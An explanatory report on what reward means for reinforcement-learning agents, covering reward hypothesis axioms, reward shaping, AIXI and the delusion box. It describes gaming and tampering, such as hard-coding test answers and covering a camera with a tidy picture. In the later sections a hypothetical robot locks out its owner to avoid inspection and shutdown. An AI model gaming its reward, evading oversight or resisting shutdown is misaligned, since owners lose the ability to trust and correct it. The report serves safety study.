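# Reward in Reinforcement Learning: Utility or Information Signal

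## What reward is and three ways to read it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system gets better at a task by trial and error. The system acts, a number called reward comes back, and a learning algorithm uses that number to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games, control robots and choose advertisements. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it has also been a standard stage in building the language models behind chatbots.

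Researchers disagree about what reward means for the trained system. Some think the system values reward itself, in which case a capable enough system would try to get as much of it as possible, by any means. Others treat reward as evidence about something else that is valuable, and still others treat it as only an input to the training procedure. The disagreement matters for AI safety because each reading implies different failures and different ways to prevent them.

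### States, actions and returns

The standard model has two parts, an agent and an environment. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the positions of the pieces on a board or the furniture in a room. The agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent often sees only part of the state, such as what is in front of a camera. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters.

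An agent that always took the largest immediate reward would do badly at most tasks, so the algorithms work with the return, a sum of rewards over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from time t as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also think of 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction will stop at the next step.

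The value function gives the average return an agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows its policy. Reward is immediate, while value predicts future reward. For example, when a chess player gives up a queen to force checkmate, the resulting position gives no reward but has a very high value. "Value" is a technical term for this prediction, and using it does not establish what an agent cares about.

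A utility function is an older idea, from economics and decision theory. It assigns a number to every outcome so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected number. Suppose an agent's utilities for three outcomes are 10, 4 and 0. A coin flip between the best and the worst has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers the coin flip to getting the middle outcome for certain. The numbers summarise the agent's preferences and are not something the agent collects.

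Murphy points out that choosing a policy to maximise expected summed reward is an instance of maximising expected utility, with the return as the utility. The field's ordinary language also makes it easy to think that an agent wants reward. For example, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes a passage from the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which "a reinforcement learning agent's goal is to maximize a numerical reward signal".

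### Where a language model's reward comes from

To build a language model, developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in documents, then put it through post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into instruction tuning on example answers, tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the vocabulary above, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the policy is the network. The reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete. The grader is whatever assigns the reward, whether a program, another model or a person.

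For tasks such as summarising a text or writing a poem there is no answer key, so the reward comes from a model of human preferences. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the first answer about 73% of the time. Once the reward model fits the recorded choices, it can grade any number of new answers without a person. Developers can also replace the human raters with a language model. In both cases they usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model, because a policy heavily optimized against a reward model tends to overfit to it.

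Mathematics and programming allow automatic checks. The grader compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the right output for particular inputs. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Lambert describes training on this reward as the newest type of post-training. The check avoids the guesswork in a learned model of approval, but it covers only the cases its writer thought to include.

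### A robot and a camera

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates accident risks with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. A simpler version of that robot is enough to distinguish the readings of reward. The robot works in one room. At every step, a camera sends a picture to a program, which outputs a reward of 1 if the picture shows a tidy room and 0 if it does not. The owner wants the room to be tidy.

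*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, the number that reaches the agent. For the robot, the intended reward depends on the room, while the observed reward depends on the camera's picture of it. The two usually agree, but they would differ if somebody taped a photograph of a tidy room over the lens.

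**Reward as utility.** On this reading, reward is what the agent values. Suppose the designers build the robot as a planner that uses a model to predict the outcome of each possible plan, then carries out the plan with the highest predicted return. Take γ = 0.99 and assume no new mess ever appears. Cleaning the room takes 20 steps, after which the reward is 1 forever, for a return of about 82. Taping up the photograph takes only 2 steps, for a return of about 98. If the planner can foresee both results, it picks the photograph. The robot is working as designed, because it ranks plans by reward, the objective its designers gave it.

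**Reward as evidence.** The designers could instead write an objective about the room itself and let the robot treat the reward as an observation, much as a person treats a thermometer reading. Say the robot starts out giving a 50% chance that the room is tidy, and knows that the program outputs 1 for 95% of tidy rooms and 10% of untidy ones. After seeing a 1, it should raise its estimate to about 90%. With a photograph over the lens the program outputs 1 in either case, so a robot that knows about the photograph learns nothing from the number and its estimate stays at 50%. Taping up the photograph therefore gains it nothing by its own objective. (A robot that did not know about the photograph would still draw the wrong conclusion, so the protection depends on the robot's understanding of its own sensor.)

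De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, defends a view of this kind about natural minds, including human ones, and compares reward to perception. The brain uses the signal on the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the signal is not the distance. A forum commenter writing as paul_dfr makes the same distinction in different terms. On a "constitutive" interpretation, the reward signal is what the agent optimises for, and on an "evidential" one, it is evidence of what the agent optimises for.

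The robot may also be unsure what its owner wants, not just what state the room is in. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) credits Amodei and colleagues with suggesting that an agent should treat the stated reward function as evidence about the true one. A robot built that way might take the reward for tidy pictures as a sign that its owner dislikes clutter, while allowing that the owner may also dislike broken vases, which the camera program ignores.

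**Reward as training signal.** In the last design, the policy is a network that turns sensor readings into movements, with no need for a planner or explicit beliefs. After each attempt during training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the movements that preceded a high return more likely. Murphy writes this update as a function that maps the old parameters, the agent's state, its action and the reward to new parameters. The reward is an input to the update but need not be an input to the policy. After training, the owner could turn off the reward program and the robot would behave as before.

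In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often about eight. The algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight programs pass their tests, the passing ones get a weight of about +1.73 and the failing ones about −0.58. The algorithm then multiplies each answer's contribution to the parameter update by its weight, which makes the tokens of positively weighted answers more probable and the others less so.

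The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, recalls an earlier proposal to replace the suggestive word "reward" with "cognition-updater". On this reading, the reward number alone doesn't determine what the trained network will pursue. The robot might end up disposed to make rooms tidy, to make pictures look tidy, or to repeat a wiping motion that happened to work in the training room. Training might even produce a robot that pursues reward, but the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't imply that it will.

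The phrase "information signal" covers both reward as evidence and reward as training signal, since in both cases the number carries information and is not itself the good being sought. An agent that treats reward as evidence uses it to revise its beliefs, whereas in training an algorithm outside the policy uses it to revise the policy. Eric Drexler, who proposed building advanced AI as a set of bounded services, also treats reward as information, stating that rewards inform but are not sources of value.

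People can easily confuse these readings because some standard algorithms use reward in two roles. In temporal-difference learning, the agent keeps an estimate of each state's value, which is the long-run reward it expects from that state. After every step, it compares the old estimate with the reward it just received plus its estimate for the next state, and corrects the old estimate by part of the difference. Reward is therefore used to correct the estimates and is also the quantity being estimated. De Font-Reaulx argues that in natural agents, the signal that updates the learner can differ from the learner's target. Real systems can also mix the designs. Training may shape a network that then plans, and finding out the goal of those plans takes a separate investigation.

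### Specification gaming and reward tampering

The term "reward hacking" causes similar trouble. Amodei and colleagues used it broadly, for any easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts the designer's intent. Their examples include a robot that shuts its eyes to avoid seeing any mess and a game-playing agent that interferes with the sensor counting its score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance according to the true reward. Because that definition is based on results, it does not separate an agent that exploits a badly written rule from one that interferes with how its score is measured.

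The difference matters for questions about what agents pursue. Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a task in a way its designers did not intend. DeepMind (2020) gives the example of a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over. The measurement worked as built, but the reward rule was wrong. A coding model that hard-codes the expected test answers is a similar case.

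Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. Older texts often call it wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. Everitt and colleagues classify it by the part of the process the agent disturbs. The agent can alter the reward function itself, or the feedback that trains it. The cleaning robot would alter the function if it rewrote the camera program to output 1 for every picture. The agent can also corrupt the function's input, as the robot does when it puts the photograph over the lens. When the robot pushes dirty clothes under the bed, it exploits the fact that the camera and program check only what is visible. This isn't tampering, because both still work as their makers intended.

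The border between gaming and tampering is not perfectly sharp. Everitt and colleagues describe tampering with the input as a special kind of gaming, in which the agent pushes the relation between the world and the observation outside its intended range. A robot can normally turn its head without tampering, but covering its lens would count. A reader of Turner's essay raised a harder case in which a model asked to make a function run faster overwrote the timer to return zero. Another reader answered that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, but accepted that edge cases exist. Overwriting the timer would count as tampering under the definition used here if its reading fed into a training reward.

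If the same thing happened after training, in response to a user's request, there might be no reward to tamper with. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two situations for this reason. In the first, training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. In the second, a model cheats on a task stated in its prompt. The two often occur together, since a model that passed tests by cheating in training may well cheat later. But a model can learn to flatter from a flawed reward model without cheating on any stated task, and a model trained on documents about reward hacking can start to cheat even though no faulty reward reinforced cheating. In this report, specification gaming covers both situations, and reward tampering applies only where some process produces reward.

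Both terms describe what a system does, not why it does it. Reward-seeking is a motive. A reward-seeking system chooses actions because of what it believes the grader will reward. A reward-seeking robot would clean honestly as long as cleaning was the best way to score. A robot that hides clothes under the bed may have no representation of reward, only a habit that training strengthened.

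## What goals a reward function can express

Whether reward is treated as utility or as an information signal, a designer who uses reinforcement learning has to turn a goal into numbers, one for each step. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that this is always possible. His reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. The hypothesis is about describing goals, and it leaves open whether a network trained on reward will come to pursue reward.

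### From preferences to a sum

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified exactly when the hypothesis holds. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as everything the cleaning robot sees and does in one morning. A lottery assigns a probability to each of several histories. They start with a goal expressed as a preference ranking of lotteries rather than a number. The ranking must cover lotteries, and not just single histories, because neither the world nor the agent is fully predictable.

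The standard theory of expected utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, places four axioms on such a ranking:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third thing does not change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
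- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if ordering the options by the expected value of some utility function gives the same ranking. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

Since the ranking covers lotteries, the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox considers a self-driving car that gets 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The order is sensible, but a trip with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. A car maximizing expected return would accept any crash risk below one in six. Knox and co-workers also applied an easier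 test to published reward functions, comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions they could check failed, giving the crash the higher return.

The four axioms already deliver a kind of reward. Define the reward for a step as the rise in utility that the step brings, and the rewards will add up to the utility of the whole history. The trouble is that computing such a reward may require a memory of everything that has happened so far. Engineers normally use a Markov reward function, which depends only on the latest experience (the current state and action, say). To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories A and B, and put the same step t in front of each. The axiom requires the gap between them to change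 by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on t but not on A or B:

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The paper states this without using utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. When γ(t) is 1, for example, a coin flip between "t then A" and "B" must be as good as a coin flip between "t then B" and "A". Both lotteries give the agent the same chance of going through t, and it must not care whether t delays A or B.

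Summed reward follows in a line. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t by itself. Then

u(t then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

Applying the same rule to each step of A in turn gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, which is the ordinary return with a discount that can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward function of this kind exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms, and the theorem has a computer-checked version in the proof assistant Lean. The result also holds when the preferences belong to a designer who may observe things that the agent cannot, which is the most important case in practice.

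### Keep left or keep right

The fifth axiom excludes some ordinary goals. For example, a delivery robot might go back and forth between two corridors, starting in the first. In each corridor it can keep left or right, and either choice takes it to the other corridor. People in the building can get used to either convention, so "always left" and "always right" are both acceptable. Keeping left in one corridor and right in the other is unacceptable, because people would keep walking into the robot.

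Suppose a reward function makes both "always left" and "always right" optimal. An optimal policy takes a best action in every state it visits, so left and right are both best actions in each corridor. A policy that goes left in one corridor and right in the other is therefore optimal too.

It doesn't help to let the two acceptable policies have different returns, so long as both beat the mixtures. Write L₁ and R₁ for the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ for the second. Apart from a common factor, the returns are

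always left: L₁ + γL₂
always right: R₁ + γR₂
left, then right: L₁ + γR₂
right, then left: R₁ + γL₂

The first two lines add up to the same total as the last two, so no numbers the designer picks can make both of the first two larger than both of the last two. Under the fifth axiom, an earlier step may shrink a later preference but must never reverse it. Here the first step does reverse it, because people want the robot to keep left if it has just kept left and to keep right if it has just kept right.

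This example is a relabelled version of one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). In the paper, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and can instruct a learner, Bob, only through reward. Her task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of Bob's possible sequences of states and actions. For each form, the paper proves that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward function works. Reward cannot express some tasks even if Alice can also choose the discount factor. In another of the paper's examples, a robot on a grid must keep moving in one direction, with all four directions equally acceptable.

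To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets in each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are probably a poor guide to the tasks people care about, so the exact shares mean little for engineering. The test itself may be more useful, because it is an efficient algorithm that either returns a suitable reward function or establishes that there is none. Abel and colleagues also warn designers who want one reward function to work in many environments that a task can be expressible in each environment separately even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them.

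Some of the counterexamples are easy to dismiss. In one, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues answer that the two policies produce identical histories, so on their account there is no reason to prefer one to the other. This reply seems right.

A reward function can express the corridor goal if the state includes the side that the robot kept to last time. The robot then gets a reward of 1 whenever it keeps to the same side again, so "always left" and "always right" both get 1 on every step after the first, while the mixtures get nothing. Researchers often implement this sort of memory as a reward machine, a small finite-state device that tracks what has happened and sets the reward accordingly. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses a probabilistic version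 for objectives that ordinary Markov rewards cannot express. The limit that Abel and colleagues found therefore depends on how the state is described. A richer description makes more goals expressible, but it also gives the agent more states to learn about.

### Giving up an axiom

The other axioms exclude goals too. Anyone who writes down a reward function accepts completeness, for instance, which requires that any two outcomes be comparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang has questioned this for values such as happiness and justice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, counts the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that researchers rarely examine. It recommends keeping the hypothesis while stating its conditions explicitly, and dropping the other two: modelling environments carefully without a standard model of an agent, and treating learning as the search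 for a solution, after which learning can stop.

Constraints cause a more practical problem. Suppose the delivery robot must make as many deliveries as possible while breaking, on average, no more than half an object per day. Plan A makes one delivery and breaks nothing. Plan B makes two deliveries and breaks one object, which is over the limit, so A is better. If each plan is mixed half and half with a day spent doing nothing, A averages half a delivery and no breakages, while B averages one delivery and half a breakage. B is now within the limit, so it is better than A. Independence forbids this reversal. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained objectives can also violate continuity.

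A defender of the axioms could reply that the constraint is at fault, because it allows the robot to break things if it has taken a chance on a day off. That reply is fair here but less persuasive for risk aversion, which many people would endorse on reflection. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to add 0 or 1. If the objective is the average total minus a large enough penalty for variance, the agent should choose whichever number it did not get, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward function makes this the uniquely optimal behavior unless the state includes the first number.

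Recent work has mostly studied what happens when one axiom is dropped. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops continuity. Reward then becomes a list of numbers that the agent compares in order, using later numbers only to break ties. For example, an agent might compare safety first, and speed only when safety is equal. The paper identifies a simple condition under which preferences need two such numbers. It also shows that optimal policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with ordinary rewards, unlike optimal policies for constrained objectives.

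Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which is extra reward for keeping the choice of action random. This bonus violates the independence axiom if the axiom covers the agent's own coin flips, because independence implies that a coin flip between two equally good actions is no better than either one. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the classical axioms only to randomness in the environment, and derives the bonus from its axioms.

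A more radical objection comes from biology. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that a single number can combine several drives. But it argues that drives such as thirst work as minimal criteria, because the body has lethal limits, and that no scalar reward maximised in expectation can represent such a goal. This seems too strong. A reward of 1 for every step on which all the vital variables stay within their limits expresses the goal of surviving as long as possible. But it does not express the attitude of an animal that stops caring about thirst once it has drunk enough, since a maximiser would keep reducing the risk of dehydration for ever.

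### Many rewards for one goal

If a reward function can express a goal, many others can express it too. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares reward to the words of a sentence and preferences over policies to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies the same way.

Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, although scale can affect training, as the later example of agents trained on many games at once shows. Adding a constant can change the ranking, and Knox notes that it is harmless only if all possible paths from a given state are equally long. An agent that gets −1 per step until it leaves a maze should take the shortest way out. If every reward is raised by 2, the agent gets +1 per step and should never leave.

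The most useful changes of this kind come from reward shaping. A robot that gets a reward only at its destination may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so designers often add a bonus for progress. This rewards a means as if it were an end, and it often goes wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported on an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus on every lap.

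Suppose an agent starts 5 steps from a goal that gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, and γ is 0.99. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for every step away. Walking straight to the goal gives a return of about 14.5, with 4.9 from bonuses and 9.6 from the goal. Stepping forwards and backwards forever gives a bonus on every second step, for a return of about 50.3, so the agent maximises its return by never reaching the goal.

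Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. Their method gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which the designer can choose freely. For a move from s to s′ the agent gets an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … , sₙ, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

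The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels in the same way against the third, and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, the first term goes to 0, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0. Either way, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The return of every policy from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the policy that was best before is still best.

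If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the earlier agent, starting 5 steps away, earns an extra 1.04 for a step forwards and loses 0.95 for stepping back. Pacing back and forth forever and walking straight to the goal both earn a discounted total of 5 in extra reward. With the goal's own reward added, the direct route is worth 14.6, while pacing is still worth 5. Abel and Ho give a human version, in which a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours sets a daily target of beating yesterday's time. The runner must also mind getting slower, or the best plan would be to slow down and improve repeatedly.

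Ng and co-workers also proved a partial converse, that potential-based bonuses are the only additive bonuses sure to preserve the optimal policies when the designer cannot rule out any pattern of transitions between states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises every transformation of a reward function that leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

This abundance is consistent with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, which makes the reward function unique apart from its scale. The theorem fixes the ranking of every finite history, while shaping preserves only the ranking of policies over the whole task. After finitely many steps the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) still counts, so shaping changes how histories with different endings compare. Someone watching a trained agent usually sees only its behaviour over the whole task, and even perfectly optimal behaviour is compatible with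 infinitely many reward functions.

Shaping also fits well with the view that reward is a training signal. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, reports a result by Eric Wiewiora that a designer can get the same benefit as shaping by adding the potential to the learner's initial value estimates. So the extra rewards can serve purely as a hint about where to look, without changing the goal.

In practice, designers often skip the safe method. Thirteen of the 19 papers on autonomous driving in Knox's review used shaped rewards, such as a reward for keeping the car near the centre of its lane. Knox and co-workers could fully reconstruct the reward functions in eight of those 13, and none of the eight used a recognised safe method or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that agents given newer,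 complex bonuses for exploring can still maximise the bonus at the expense of the task.

### The best reward for a limited agent

Safe shaping assumes that the designer wants to keep the original optimal policy. But a limited agent may never find that policy, in which case a reward function with a different optimal policy can produce better results.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) framed the choice of reward function as a search problem, now known as the optimal reward problem. They distinguished the fitness function, which scores an agent's entire history by what the designer wants or evolution selects for, from the reward function, which drives the agent's learning. Most work treats the two as one. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness over a set of environments.

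Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on an agent that lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for every step it was not hungry. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Each reward function assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so it penalised thirst even though thirst did not count towards fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. The size of the penalty also mattered, because agents with too large a reward for water neglected to eat.

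A perfect learner would eventually work out for itself that it must drink in order to eat. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested whether such rewards make up for an agent's limits, using a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when standing on it and cannot remember which corridors it has checked. The designer's objective is the number of worms eaten. The alternative reward function combined a reward for eating, weighted 0.147, with a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place, weighted 0.989. Each result is an average over 200 runs of 200,000 steps.

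| Agent | Worms eaten per step | Roughly one worm every |
|---|---|---|
| Limited agent, rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | 116,000 steps |
| Random agent | 0.0060 | 167 steps |
| Limited agent, best reward found | 0.0745 | 13 steps |
| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 | 9 steps |

When the bird agent was rewarded with the designer's own objective, it did far worse than acting at random would have, probably because it planned with a model that could not represent where the worm had gone. A bonus for novelty made it search the corridors in turn, which raised its performance to almost two thirds of that of an agent with a proper memory.

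In another experiment the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Replacing the designer's objective with a better reward function helped most at intermediate planning depths. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, no other reward function beat the designer's objective. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from a reward that differs from the designer's objective.

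If so, a reward function that suits a weak learner can work badly once the learner improves. The bird's best reward put nearly all of its weight on novelty, and a sufficiently good planner would probably keep moving through the corridors just for the novelty. Knox found a related effect on the hungry-and-thirsty grid, where reward functions that performed best in one learning context could be suboptimal in another. This matters because designers normally choose rewards by trial and error. Of the 24 expert practitioners in Knox's survey, 92% had used it for their most recent reward function. A designer who keeps adjusting the numbers until the behaviour looks right is fitting them to a particular learner as well as to the goal.

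## Agents that plan to maximise reward

The simulated bird needed a bonus for novelty because it was a poor planner. A very good planner creates the opposite problem, because it can find ways of getting reward that its designer never thought of, including tampering with the camera, the wiring or the program that produces the number. Interpreting reward as utility fits this kind of agent best.

### AIXI

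In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that plans to maximise reward and starts out knowing nothing about its particular environment. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) sets out a version in which every reward is a number between 0 and 1.

To make predictions, AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe. Each environment ν starts with a weight of 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment whose shortest program is three bits shorter than another's therefore starts with eight times the weight. Environments that predict the wrong observations or rewards lose weight as AIXI gains experience. With the updated weights, AIXI assigns probability ξ(e | h, a) to receiving the observation and reward e after the history h and the action a.

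To plan, AIXI works out the value of every history it might reach:

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) × [r(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Here r(e) is the reward contained in e, and V is 0 at the end of the agent's life. This version leaves out discounting. AIXI takes the action that gives the maximum. Because V appears on both sides, the formula covers every step to the end of the agent's life and automatically accounts for what the agent might learn. An action that reduces reward now can still be the best choice if the resulting knowledge brings in more reward later.

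No computer can run AIXI exactly. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls it a theory rather than an algorithm, because a program can only approach AIXI's choices in the limit. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) introduced a practical agent built on the same principle.

AIXI is optimal only on average. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, but other agents can do better in particular environments. AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on the weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Jan Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", under which the agent starts out strongly believing that any departure from some fixed policy will bring zero reward for ever. Such an agent has no reason to test this belief and may act badly for its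 whole life.

AIXI's formula sums only the reward, r. It has no term for the owner's wishes, and the state of the room matters only through its effect on r.

### The delusion box

The wiki entry *Delusion Box* recounts an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau formalised this worry in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their delusion box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At every step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a piece of code to the box, which runs the code on the incoming observation before the agent receives it. At first, the box passes observations on unchanged.

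Ring and Orseau compared four agents with the same basic design as AIXI but different things to maximise. They mostly offered arguments rather than formal proofs.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The rewards it receives | Sets its reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, the sooner the better | Feeds itself the observations that count as success |
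| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of hypotheses about the world it can rule out | Does not use it consistently |

Let P be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects per step without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, since the reward is 1 if the box is real. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent assumes perfect rewards in every world without a box. The first bound is larger once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), so with r̄ at 0.72, the agent will use the box by the time it is 78% sure that the box exists.

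The goal-seeking agent will try to fake success even when the chance of it working is much lower. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so if faking success takes 5 steps and real success takes 20, a 1 in 33,000 chance is enough. This case is important because the agent has its own goal and no reward signal, yet it still fakes success because the goal refers to observations instead of to the world.

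The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box because it can learn little about the world from output it has programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that an agent of this kind may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent does not deceive itself, but its goal is information, and its owner presumably wants other things too, such as a tidy room.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In the special case they analyse, the reinforcement-learning agent can get a reward of 1 at every step as long as its code stays intact, and gets 0 if a simpler program replaces it. Maximising reward then requires the same behaviour as trying to survive. The agent can also keep watching for threats, because it has to falsify only the reward and not its other observations.

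They compare the agent's use of the box to human drug use. De Font-Reaulx uses the comparison to argue against treating reward as utility in natural agents. If the reward signal itself is utility, science and love are only means of producing it, and the best life consists of pressing a button. But people regard such behaviour as pathological and can resist it on reflection. This is a good reason to doubt that people work like AIXI, but it does not rule out building a machine that does.

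### The cleaning robot over 100 steps

The result looks inevitable because the box gives the agent complete control of its inputs. The cleaning robot from the opening section faces a trade-off. Suppose it has 100 steps left and does not discount later rewards. New mess keeps appearing, so a robot that has tidied the room and keeps cleaning earns an average reward of 0.9 per step.

- Cleaning takes 20 steps and then earns 0.9 for each of the other 80, for a return of 72.
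- Covering the camera with a picture of a tidy room takes 5 steps and then earns 1 for each of the other 95, for a return of 95.

The robot covers the camera. The owner could make this harder, but cleaning would become the better plan only if covering took more than 28 steps. The result also depends on how far ahead the robot plans. If covering takes 25 steps, the robot will clean if it has fewer than 70 steps left and cover the camera if it has more.

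Supervision helps up to a point. Suppose the owner might look in as soon as the picture is up and switch the robot off, for a return of 0. Cleaning is then the better plan if the chance of this is above 24%. But if the robot can also lock the door, which takes another 5 steps and keeps the owner out, then locking the door and covering the camera is worth 90, whatever the owner intended to do. The robot will lock the door first if the chance of an inspection is above about 5%. It does this because possible interference lowers the expected return, not because it dislikes its owner.

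### A utility function over histories

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed fixing this problem by replacing the external reward with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of observations and actions. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected score. It gains nothing by changing the number on the reward channel, because it does not add up numbers from that channel.

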